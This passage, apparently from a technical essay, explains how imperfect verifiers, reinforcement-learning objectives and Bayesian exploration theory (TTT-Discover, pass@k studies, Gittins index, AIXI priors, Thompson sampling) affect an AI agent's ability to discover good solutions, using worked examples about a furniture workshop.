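So far we have assumed that the agent knows exactly how good each design is. In practice, it usually relies on a verifier that makes mistakes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss unusual cases, and that automatic checks of maths answers often fail to recognise some valid ones.

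A design can get the highest score because it is good or because the verifier overrated it, so choosing the highest score selects for both quality and error. Suppose the verifier's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, the same as the spread of B's designs. The top-scoring design out of 100 then has an expected score of about 103 orders but an expected quality of only 76.6, so half of its apparent lead over the average design is error.

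When both quality and errors are normal, the expected quality of the chosen design is

mean + r × standard deviation × lead

where r is the correlation between score and quality, and the lead is the figure from the table. In this example r is 0.71. The same verifier would do even worse with A's designs, which differ less from one another, and would pick one with an expected quality of 64. So B still does better.

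The design with the highest score is seldom the best one. For 100 designs, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 0.91 as the correlation between scores and actual quality needed for even a 50% chance that it is. But the chosen design can still be far better than average.

A very poor verifier can make method B the worse choice. When Girotra and colleagues asked the groups to rank their own ideas, the rankings had a correlation below 0.2 with independent judges' ratings. If r were 0.2 for the chair designs, the design chosen from 100 by method B would average 57.5 orders, less than the average for a single design by method A. If r is the same for both methods, B is the better choice only if r is above 0.4.

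With errors like these, making more attempts never lowers the expected quality of the chosen design. More attempts can lower it if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this by comparing the highest score among right answers with the highest among wrong ones.

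Suppose right answers score 8 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If the verifier compares one right answer with one wrong answer, it prefers the right one 91% of the time. But as the number of answers grows, the highest score among the wrong ones rises twice as fast. Yano and colleagues estimate roughly when it catches up:

N* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

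Here μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. With the same √(2 ln N) approximation as before, this gives e^4.5, or about 90 answers. The more accurate formula by Balakrishnan and colleagues puts the crossover at about 450 answers of each kind. By then the verifier chooses a wrong answer roughly half the time, and its error rate rises with more attempts. A verifier that does well in one-to-one comparisons can therefore be bad at picking one answer out of thousands.

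Even a verifier that only approves or rejects answers becomes less trustworthy as right answers become rarer. If a fraction α of answers are right and the verifier wrongly approves a fraction ε of the others, but approves every right answer, then the share of approved answers that are wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

With ε at 5%, this share is about 5% when half of all answers are right, but 83% when only 1% are.

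*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in solutions to maths problems. Human experts rechecked solutions that a verifier had approved and rejected 28% of them on problems where the model had needed two attempts to get a solution approved, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. Two language models also rechecked the solutions and rejected far fewer, so a second automatic check may not reveal how serious the problem is.

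An imperfect verifier can still be useful when right answers are common. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training a small model on short programming problems, with another language model judging its answers. The trained model scored 0.869 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.884 when unit tests supplied the rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's real performance peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The experiment included only one run with each judge.

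Rare discoveries require a much more accurate verifier than common ones. Suppose one attempt in a million succeeds, and the verifier approves every success but also one failure in 100,000. In a million attempts, it will approve about ten failures and one success. This error rate would be disastrous if the agent acted on the first approval, but quite good if a person could examine all the approved candidates before anyone used them.

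## Does training for reliable answers reduce a model's ability to discover?

Training for reliable answers often reduces a model's ability to discover if the training rewards only average performance. Several studies find that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to be right on the first attempt, but less likely to be right at least once in hundreds of attempts. Developers can avoid much of this loss by rewarding rare strategies, and can train a model to aim for one excellent result instead of a good average.

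### How training narrows a model's answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for language models, the model answers the same question several times. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, the average score over many attempts.

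Researchers often measure the results with pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model can use two approaches to a type of problem. The first works on 60% of the problems and the second on the other 40%, but the model can't predict which one a problem needs. If it picks an approach at random each time, pass@1 is 50% and pass@10 is 99.9%. Expected reward is highest if the model always uses the first approach. Pass@1 then rises to 60%, but pass@10 falls to 60%, because all ten attempts fail on the problems that need the second approach.

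A rare approach also has few chances to be rewarded. If a model uses an approach in 2% of its attempts and training samples eight attempts per question, none of the eight will use that approach for about 85% of questions. Because probabilities add up to 1, the missing approach becomes rarer whenever training makes other approaches more likely.

Penalties can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which penalising an unlikely answer mostly benefits the answer that was already the most likely. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and training penalises the third, a small standard update changes the probabilities to about 71.8%, 19.5% and 8.7%. The second answer becomes less likely even though training didn't penalise it.

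Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out when a reward narrows a model's choice of the next token. If H is the entropy of that choice, raising the score of a token with probability p lowers the entropy when p is above e^(−H) and raises it when p is below. In the example, H is 0.80 and the threshold is 45%, so rewarding the 70% option narrows the choice and rewarding either of the others widens it. For a full GRPO step the threshold is slightly different, and the effects would cancel out on average if rewards were unrelated to how likely a token was. The narrowing therefore happens because most rewards go to what models already tend to do.

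The effect can also spread between questions. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) found that two small models represent quite different texts in similar ways internally. As a result, rewarding a token in one context tends to make it more likely in others, which increases the model's confidence in general.

### The dispute over pass@k

Yang Yue and colleagues started the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). During training, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions it could already reach, and puts some of them out of reach.

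They also tried two simple remedies. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the original model still did better once k was large enough. Adding a penalty for diverging from the original model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, even though such a penalty might be expected to protect variety.

Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) disagree with this interpretation. They argue that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses. A high pass@k can come from luck, since a model that guesses among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. If training replaces guesses with reasoning, pass@k may fall even though the model has improved at the task.

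This objection is strongest where the verifier checks only a final answer. In a search for a faster program or a better mathematical construction, the verifier checks the whole program or construction, so one found by luck is as valuable as any other, and a fall in pass@k is a real loss.

Not every model shows a fall. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), reinforcement learning kept Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B clearly ahead of their original versions as the number of attempts increased, although the lead of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, shrank. But the experiment stopped at 16 attempts, so it did not test the 128 and 256 attempts at which Yue and colleagues reported losses.

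In 2026, Huo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions and measured its pass@128 on a mathematics competition every 100 steps. The score did not rise steadily for any of the three training set sizes. Their remedy alternates GRPO with phases in which the model learns to imitate a selection of its own earlier answers, favoring those to which it assigns low probability. On the BRUMO benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained this way reached a pass@128 of 63.3%, 10 points higher than with GRPO alone.

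### Rewarding rare strategies

A model's answers can vary without containing any new ideas. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two answers may both use the quadratic formula and differ only in how much working they show. An answer that factorises the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 uses a different strategy. A token-based measure may count all three as different.

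Hu and colleagues therefore reward variety in strategy. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and a larger language model sorts them into groups that share a high-level plan. The training signal for each attempt becomes

(GRPO's usual signal) / f^α

where f is the number of attempts in the same group and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 1, if six attempts use the formula and one factorises, each of the six gets a sixth of its usual signal and the factorisation gets all of it.

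The researchers averaged pass@k over every k up to a limit. On problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition, the original Qwen2.5-7B averaged 30.2% for k up to 256. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this to 27.3%, and the reward for rare strategies raised it to 33.5%. In physics, ordinary training beat the original model for k up to 64 (22.8% against 21.2%) but did worse for k up to 256 (30.4% against 32.2%). The new reward beat both at each limit, with 23.6% and 34.7%. It also beat two other methods for preserving variety when the researchers tried all three on Qwen3-8B.

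To check strategies directly, people compared the model's correct solutions to 20 AIME problems with a list of methods humans had used. In 32 attempts, the trained model found more of these methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five methods, while the original found two. This is the clearest evidence in these studies of new strategies rather than new wording, but it doesn't show how many methods ordinary reinforcement learning would have lost, because the comparison is with the original model.

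The formula divides penalties as well as rewards, so a common mistake gets a reduced penalty while a rare approach that fails gets the full one. As a side effect, a model might learn to avoid unusual approaches that don't work straight away.

### Training for one great solution

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a method for problems where only the best attempt counts. It trains a model on a single unsolved problem while the model tries to solve it, and the model doesn't have to be useful for anything else afterwards.

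The method keeps an archive of past solutions and their scores, and repeats the following steps 50 times:

1. It picks eight solutions from the archive as starting points.
2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve on each one, by reasoning and writing code.
3. A verifier runs the code and scores the 512 results.
4. The best new solutions go into the archive.
5. Training adjusts the model, with most of the weight on the highest-scoring attempts.

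At the end, the method returns the best solution it has found. It chooses each starting point s by the highest value of

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the score of the best solution that came directly from s, or the score of s itself if the model hasn't started from s yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. T is the number of times the model has started from any solution, n(s) is the number of times it has started from s or its descendants, and c is a constant. The second term favours good solutions that the model has rarely tried to improve.

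Similar formulas in game-playing programs set Q to the average result. Suppose three attempts to improve one chair design led to designs that would bring in 60 orders each, and three attempts to improve another led to designs that would bring in 20, 20 and 95. The first has the higher average, but TTT-Discover ranks the second higher because its best result was 95. The method also avoids starting from both a solution and its descendant in the same round, which keeps one family of solutions from dominating the search.

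### An objective that pays for spread

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises E[R], the expected score. For each starting point, TTT-Discover maximises

J = ln E[e^(βR)]

where β is a positive number that sets how much the highest scores count. To see the effect, write μ for the average score and expand the exponential:

E[e^(βR)] = 1 + βμ + (β²/2) E[R²] + …

Since ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + …, taking the logarithm gives

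J = βμ + (β²/2)(E[R²] − μ²) + …

The expression in brackets is the variance of the scores, so

J = βμ + (β²/2) Var(R) + …

The first term is ordinary expected reward, which doesn't depend on spread. The second increases with spread, and it matters more as β grows. For normally distributed scores, the later terms are all zero. For the workshop's two ways of designing chairs, J is 60β + 12.5β² for method A, which modifies last year's chair, and 50β + 112.5β² for method B, which starts from scratch. Method B has the higher J when β is above 0.1. When β is very large, J depends almost entirely on the best possible score.

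The change also affects mediocre attempts. Suppose four attempts score 1, 3, 3 and 5. Ordinary training leaves the two that scored 3 about as likely as before. With β = 1, the new objective makes them less likely, along with the worst attempt, and only the attempt that scored 5 becomes more likely.

A large fixed β makes early training unstable, and a small one has little effect later, when all the scores are close together. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each group of attempts to keep the weights about as concentrated as they would be if half of the attempts shared all the weight equally.

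This objective rewards spread in scores, which can come from one strategy with erratic results or a verifier with noisy measurements as well as from variety in strategy. Once the model has found the best available solution, J is highest if the model produces only that solution. When scores are pass or fail, J depends only on the probability of passing, so it doesn't reward keeping a second strategy that succeeds less often. Yuksekgonul and colleagues apply the method only to problems with graded scores.

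### What TTT-Discover achieved

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at a cost of about $500 per problem. They compared the results with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without further training. The training run also used 25,600 attempts.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
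| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program, running time in microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from gene data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The Erdős problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. Repeated sampling alone broke the record and accounts for over a third of the improvement. The GPU program performs an operation used in AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Sampling alone did very badly on it, while TTT-Discover beat the best human entry by 15%. On a second GPU problem, TTT-Discover didn't beat the best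 human.

Others have since beaten some of these records. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, timed the GPU program again with their own software. It took 1,262 microseconds, while the leading public entry took 1,128 under the same conditions.

The comparison with sampling changes two things at once, because TTT-Discover both trains the model and reuses old solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated these effects by removing parts of the method on the GPU problem, timing every version with their own evaluator:

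| Version | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Archive, with β fixed at 2 | 1,484 |
| Archive, with training on expected reward | 1,986 |
| Archive, with no training | 2,061 |
| Full training objective, with no archive | 5,274 |
| Training on expected reward, with no archive | 5,329 |
| No training and no archive | 5,352 |

The archive made the biggest difference, and training hardly helped without it. When the archive was used, training on expected reward cut the running time by only 4%, whereas training on the new objective cut it by 42%. The formula for choosing starting points mattered less, since a much cruder rule still reached 1,329.

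These results support the new objective, but they come from a single problem, and the researchers say more tuning might have helped the other versions. The gain from adjusting β also suggests that the preference for spread explains only part of the benefit. Another part probably comes from magnifying small differences late in the run, when a slightly faster program would otherwise earn almost the same reward as its parent.

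### Keeping several approaches alive

The objective doesn't protect variety in strategy, so a run can still settle on one approach too early. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026) measures this and tries to prevent it. Its method, UG-TTT, makes five slightly different versions of one frozen model by adding a small set of trainable weights for each. Where the versions' predictions for the next token differ, the model probably hasn't learned much yet, so training adds a bonus for attempts that contain such differences. Another term keeps the five versions from becoming identical.

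They sorted correct solutions to four mathematical problems into families, such as different search algorithms, and calculated the entropy of the families. By the last of six rounds, the average entropy was 0.65 bits for TTT-Discover, equivalent to about 1.6 equally common families, and 1.42 bits for UG-TTT, equivalent to about 2.7. Under TTT-Discover, a single family made up 82% to 93% of the correct solutions.

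The best result improved on three of the four problems, by less than half a percent each, and was 0.03% worse on the Erdős problem. Small gains can matter when researchers are competing for records. UG-TTT matched the best known result for packing circles into a square after only 384 attempts. Some of the winning solutions also came from families that had nearly or completely disappeared under TTT-Discover.

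But Riaz and colleagues ran each version only once, with an 8-billion-parameter model. They also switched a time-saving feature on for two problems and off for the other two, after seeing how it affected the results. On the second autocorrelation inequality, the feature lowered the best score by 0.0148, more than UG-TTT's advantage of 0.0031 without it. The evidence that UG-TTT preserved variety is therefore stronger than the evidence that this variety led to better discoveries. The families are a rough measure of strategy, because the researchers assigned them by searching the code for certain text patterns.

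*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a kind of curiosity. A small network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change from one token to the next. The model gets a bonus where the prediction is unusually poor and a penalty where it is unusually good, but only at tokens that weren't the model's first choice. The bonus shrinks as training goes on.

They compared CURIO with the same training without the bonus, using Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 235 billion parameters and averaging three runs each. At all three sizes, CURIO did better on five of six mathematical problems and equally well on the sixth, circle packing. The largest gain was on a problem about matrices of plus and minus ones, where the biggest model scored 0.928 with CURIO and 0.785 without the bonus. CURIO also did better at removing noise from gene data.

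Most of the other gains were tiny, and Feng and colleagues don't report how much the three runs varied. On the Erdős problem, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.380932 with the bonus and 0.380995 without it. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already reported 0.380932 for ordinary TTT-Discover with a model of the same family and size. For most problems, Feng and colleagues also chose the bonus strength that had worked best on that problem, and on some problems the strongest setting did worse than no bonus.

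CURIO's programs varied more than the control's on a measure that compares length, number of lines and characters. These are differences in the programs' text, which don't reliably indicate whether the programs use different algorithms. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither this measure nor the curiosity bonus shows that the model was trying new ideas.

### Separating ideas from execution

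Results also vary because models make mistakes when they carry out a plan. If a good idea fails because of a programming error, training will make the model less likely to propose that idea again. Extra randomness can make this worse, because it produces more errors along with more ideas.

Jiang and colleagues deal with this by dividing the work between two models. A small model suggests, in plain language, how to change an existing solution, and a larger model writes the code. Training adjusts only the small model, using an objective like TTT-Discover's. On a problem about packing irregular shapes, an 8-billion-parameter model paired with the larger GLM-5.2 scored 91.89 with this training and 84.85 without it. A trained 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the whole solution itself scored only 41.63, but much of that gap must come from GLM-5.2 being far better at writing code.

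The arrangement can also be cheaper. With gpt-oss-120b writing the code, it scored 83.19 on the same problem for about $120, while training gpt-oss-120b directly with TTT-Discover scored 83.72 for about $283. The experiment shows that training can improve a model's strategies separately from its execution, but Jiang and colleagues didn't measure whether the adviser's ideas became more or less varied.

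## Does a coherent agent explore too little?

An agent with coherent preferences can still explore. If it maximises expected utility, it will often pass up the option that looks best in order to learn about another. But how much it explores depends on its beliefs, and a coherent agent with a bad enough starting belief can go forever without running the one experiment that would correct it.

### Why a coherent agent wants information

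The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and shows that Frank Ramsey and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had found similar arguments by 1931.

Suppose the purchasing assistant can buy varnish from its usual supplier, which is worth 7, or from a new one, which is worth 10 if the varnish is good and 2 if it is bad. If good and bad are equally likely, the new supplier is worth 6 on average, so the assistant stays with the usual one. Suppose also that another workshop has used the new varnish and will describe it for free. If the assistant asks, half the time it hears that the varnish is good and gets 10, and half the time it hears that the varnish is bad and gets 7 from the usual supplier. Asking first is therefore worth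 8.5 on average.

In general, let A₁, A₂ and so on be the available actions and E₁, E₂ and so on the possible results of an observation. The two ways of proceeding are worth

choosing now: maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

learning first: Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

An agent that chooses now has to pick one action without knowing the result. If it learns the result first, it can pick a different action for each possible result. It could still pick the same action every time, so it can't do worse than if it had chosen now, and it does better if at least one result would change its choice.

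*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses a geometrical form of the same fact: the best expected utility an agent can get is a convex function of its beliefs, so its graph never bends downwards. If q is the probability that the new varnish is good, the assistant's best expected utility is the larger of 7 and 2 + 8q. This stays at 7 until q reaches 62.5%, then rises to 10 when q is 100%. Getting news that might move q either way can therefore raise the assistant's expected utility but can't lower it.

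Good's result requires that the observation uses no time, money or other resources, that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and then chooses what looks best, and that observing doesn't change what the actions are worth. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Finding out who the villain is would spoil the novel, so the reader is better off not knowing. London and Mohseni (2025) point out in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that other people's reactions can also make information harmful. If a timber yard heard that the assistant had checked its rivals and found them all out of stock, it might raise its price.

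### When learning has a cost

An agent usually learns about an option by trying it, and meanwhile it gives up the best option it knows. Suppose the timber supplier delivers on time in 60% of cases, and an on-time delivery is worth 1 and anything else 0. A new yard opens, and the assistant considers every on-time rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for it. After s on-time deliveries in n orders from the new yard, the assistant estimates the yard's rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, then moves to 2/3 if the first delivery is on time and to 1/3 otherwise.

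With three orders left, using the known supplier throughout is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.80. Suppose the assistant tries the new yard first instead. If the delivery fails, it goes back to the known supplier for the other two orders, which are worth 1.20. If it succeeds, the assistant has already gained 1 and orders from the new yard again. A second success, with probability 2/3, raises the estimate to 3/4 and the assistant stays, while a failure sends it back. So the last two orders are worth 2/3 × (1 + 3/4) + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367. Trying the new yard is worth

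½ × 1.20 + ½ × (1 + 1.367) = 1.78

and the assistant should use the known supplier. With four orders left, the same reasoning gives

½ × 1.80 + ½ × (1 + 2.067) = 2.43

which beats the 2.40 from the known supplier. The assistant should now try the new yard, though it still expects that yard to be worse on the next order.

The known supplier's rate at which the two would be equally good first choices rises with the number of orders left:

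| Orders left | Break-even rate of the known supplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 59.1% |
| 4 | 61.6% |

The Gittins index extends this idea to an endless series of choices in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fixed percentage. An option's index is the guaranteed payment per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the option with the right to switch to the payment later. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe this as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. John Gittins proved that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal, so an agent with 20 possible suppliers can calculate 20 separate indexes instead of planning for every combination. Weitzman's reservation value for a closed box is also a Gittins index.

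If rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay, the new yard has an index of about 0.70. If they lose 1%, the index is about 0.87, so a patient agent would try a yard it knew nothing about before one it knew to be on time 85% of the time. The theorem requires the options to be independent and to stay the same when the agent isn't using them. Scully and Terenin acknowledge that the index solves only a limited range of problems exactly, though it often does well on others.

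Exploring optimally doesn't guarantee finding the best option. With four orders left, the assistant returns permanently to the known supplier after a single failed delivery. The new yard still has a 16% chance of being the better one, but with three orders left, testing it further isn't worthwhile.

### Varied choices from fixed preferences

Suppose the furniture workshop wants two chair designs and will produce only the better one. A safe design would bring in 60 orders. A bold one has a 35% chance of bringing in 100 and otherwise brings in none. Two safe designs would bring in 60 orders, two bold ones an expected 57.75, and one of each an expected 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 60 = 74.

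An assistant that maximises the expected best result therefore designs one safe chair and one bold one. Its ranking of pairs of designs is stable, though it might seem indecisive to someone who treated the two designs as separate choices. The expected utility axioms apply to what the agent ends up with, which here is the better chair of the pair.

If two copies of the assistant must each make one design and can't communicate, it helps if they choose at random. When each tosses a coin to decide between a safe design and a bold one, the expected best result is about 66.4 orders, compared with 60 if both choose the safe design.

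A convex utility function can also make an agent favour variable results. Suppose an agent's utility is the square of the number of orders, so each extra order counts for more than the last. One design will certainly bring in 60 orders, and another is equally likely to bring in 20 or 95. The uncertain design averages only 57.5 orders, but its expected utility is (400 + 9,025)/2, or about 4,700, against 3,600 for the certain one, so the agent always picks it. TTT-Discover's training objective works the same way when β is fixed, because ranking options by ln E[e^(βR)] gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility with the convex function e^(βR). Since the method adjusts β as it goes, no single utility function describes a whole run.

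Of the four meanings of coherence, only cross-sample consistency conflicts directly with exploration. Copies of a model that all give the same answer can't search more widely than one copy. This conflict disappears if a single agent explores in a fixed order, because every new run would then produce the same series of experiments.

Exploration fits well with unity of purpose, since a trial order serves the same end as a regular one. The two conflict only if another part of the agent undoes the experiment, for example by returning the trial timber unopened to keep the storeroom clear. Exploration competes for time with long-task coherence but also depends on it, because an assistant that forgot how the first delivery went would pay for the trial and learn nothing.

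### Agents that stop exploring for good

All of this assumes that the agent begins with sensible beliefs. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to different possibilities before seeing any evidence. It updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. If the prior is badly wrong, the agent may never collect the evidence that would correct it.

The most general results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards. No real computer could run it, but by the standards of expected utility theory it is about as coherent as an agent can be.

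Hutter conjectured that AIXI's performance, averaged over time, would in the long run match that of an agent that had known its environment from the start. Laurent Orseau refuted this in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010). *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that he proved no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can match such an agent in every computable environment, and that the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

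A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a timber yard is useless now but might become perfect in some later year. The assistant gives this a probability of 1/4 for the first year, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third and so on, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that the yard never improves. It places a trial order in year 10 and finds the yard still useless. The probability that the yard will ever improve is now 1 in 1,025. If a trial costs more than that fraction of what a perfect yard would be worth, the assistant will never place another, however long it waits, so it won't find out if the yard improves in year 11.

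The assistant is right to stop, given its beliefs. Similarly, Orseau holds in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) that AIXI's behaviour can be suboptimal in a certain sense and still be the most rational available. Whether the assistant explored too little depends on whether its initial probabilities were reasonable.

They can be very unreasonable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any computable policy, however foolish, some prior makes AIXI follow it. The construction starts with an ordinary prior mixture of environments, ξ, in which rewards lie between 0 and 1. It adds a "hell" environment, ν, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but pays nothing ever again once the agent departs from it. The new mixture is

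ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, ν has about 99% of the total weight and ξ about 1%. An agent that departs from the policy can expect an average reward of at most about 0.01, because it will almost certainly end up in hell. So it keeps to the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience can't change its mind, because ν and ξ make identical predictions for an agent that never departs from the policy.

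Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Suppose AIXI has to predict a string of zeros and ones and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that is right a third of the time, even though tossing a coin would be right half the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* described an AIXI that only prints "I am stupid" for a very long time. In the workshop, the equivalent would be an assistant convinced that every supplier would refuse to deal with it again if it ever ordered from a different timber yard. Good's theorem does not help such an agent, because the agent believes it would lose everything by getting the information.

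Leike and Hutter mention some exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward can't be deterred by the prospect of hell, and it succeeds at predicting the string. An agent may also learn to act optimally if its prior covers only environments in which it can always get back to where it was and it looks further and further ahead over time.

Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter think such priors should count as unnatural. But attempts to define a natural prior have failed so far. Shah objected to coherence arguments because any policy maximises some utility function. A similar problem arises here even though the agent's goal is fixed, because almost all policies are optimal under some prior, as stated in a reply under *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. So we can infer very little about how much an agent will explore from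 knowing that it is coherent.

### Acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis

One remedy is Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapted it to the kinds of environment that AIXI faces. The agent repeats three steps:

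1. It draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, with a probability equal to its current confidence in that hypothesis.
2. It acts as if the hypothesis were true, for long enough to cover nearly all the future reward it cares about.
3. It updates its confidence in every hypothesis and draws again.

An agent that is 99% sure that changing suppliers leads to ruin will still draw the other hypothesis about once in a hundred rounds. It then changes supplier, finds that ruin doesn't follow, and drops that belief. In the example of the new timber yard, the agent would draw an on-time rate above 60% in 40% of cases at the start and 16% after one failed delivery. Further failures make the agent less likely to return to the new yard, but never rule it out.

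Leike and colleagues prove that, in any environment to which the agent gives some prior probability, the expected gap between its performance and the best possible performance shrinks to zero. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes and doesn't extend its planning horizon too quickly, its average loss per step shrinks to zero. The theorem puts no bound on how long this takes. The agent may also keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as they become increasingly unlikely.

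*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later achieved a stronger guarantee, with an agent whose performance approaches the optimum with probability 1, provided it looks only a limited distance ahead. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy can do this in every computable environment, so randomness seems essential.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling gives up some expected value by its own estimates. Suppose the workshop has one order left and has never used the new yard. Learning about the yard can't help with later orders, so the assistant should use the known supplier, for an expected 0.60. Thompson sampling picks the new yard 40% of the time anyway, which lowers the expected result to 0.56.

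The loss from exploring can be much larger. Leike and colleagues give an example that we can picture as a choice between 101 suppliers. The first always provides 0.99. Exactly one of the others always provides 1, and the rest provide nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility, and isn't extremely patient, sticks with the first supplier and loses 0.01 per order. But under every hypothesis that a Thompson sampler can draw, one of the other 100 is the best, so it never uses the first supplier. It tries about 50 that provide nothing before it finds the one that provides 1, and needs about 5,000 orders to make up the loss.

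Preference coherence can conflict with exploration. A Thompson sampler sometimes takes actions that are worse according to its own beliefs, even after counting the value of what it might learn from them. A developer who doubts the agent's prior has good reason to want this, because the developer doesn't use the agent's beliefs to judge the result. Giving the agent a better prior would avoid the conflict, but only if someone knows which prior is better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still suggests adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to ease the problem.

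### Exploring values

An agent may also be unsure what it wants. If it settles on its goals early, it might miss better ones, just as an assistant that orders varnish without asking might miss a better varnish.

London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for this situation. Their agent has only a rough description of one option, and can distinguish two ways of carrying it out by thinking about it. They assume that the agent's present valuation of the rough option equals the average valuation it expects to have after thinking, and that the agent believes the two versions might differ in value. Given these assumptions, thinking before choosing has a positive expected benefit under broad conditions.

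For example, suppose the assistant values "buy good timber" at 6 and "buy steel" at 6.5. It realises that "good" could mean hard-wearing or locally grown, and expects that after some thought it will value one of these at 9 and the other at 3, but doesn't yet know which. The average is still 6, but after thinking, the assistant can choose the version worth 9, which is better than steel.

This can also resolve conflicts between agents. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and any division seems to give one only what the other loses. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

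The theorem doesn't determine when the agent should stop thinking. If thinking takes no time or effort and might always reveal something new, the agent has a reason to keep thinking and never act, so in practice it has to stop because of the time and effort required. The theorem also applies only to an agent clarifying commitments it already has. London and Mohseni explicitly set aside experiences that replace a person's preferences.

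Replacing a goal is harder to justify. Omohundro's chess robot has no reason to find out whether it would enjoy checkers. If someone made it love checkers, it would approve of the change afterwards, but would approve just as much of a change to a worthless goal. An agent that is open to new goals can therefore drift towards worse ones as easily as better ones, and it won't be able to tell the difference later.

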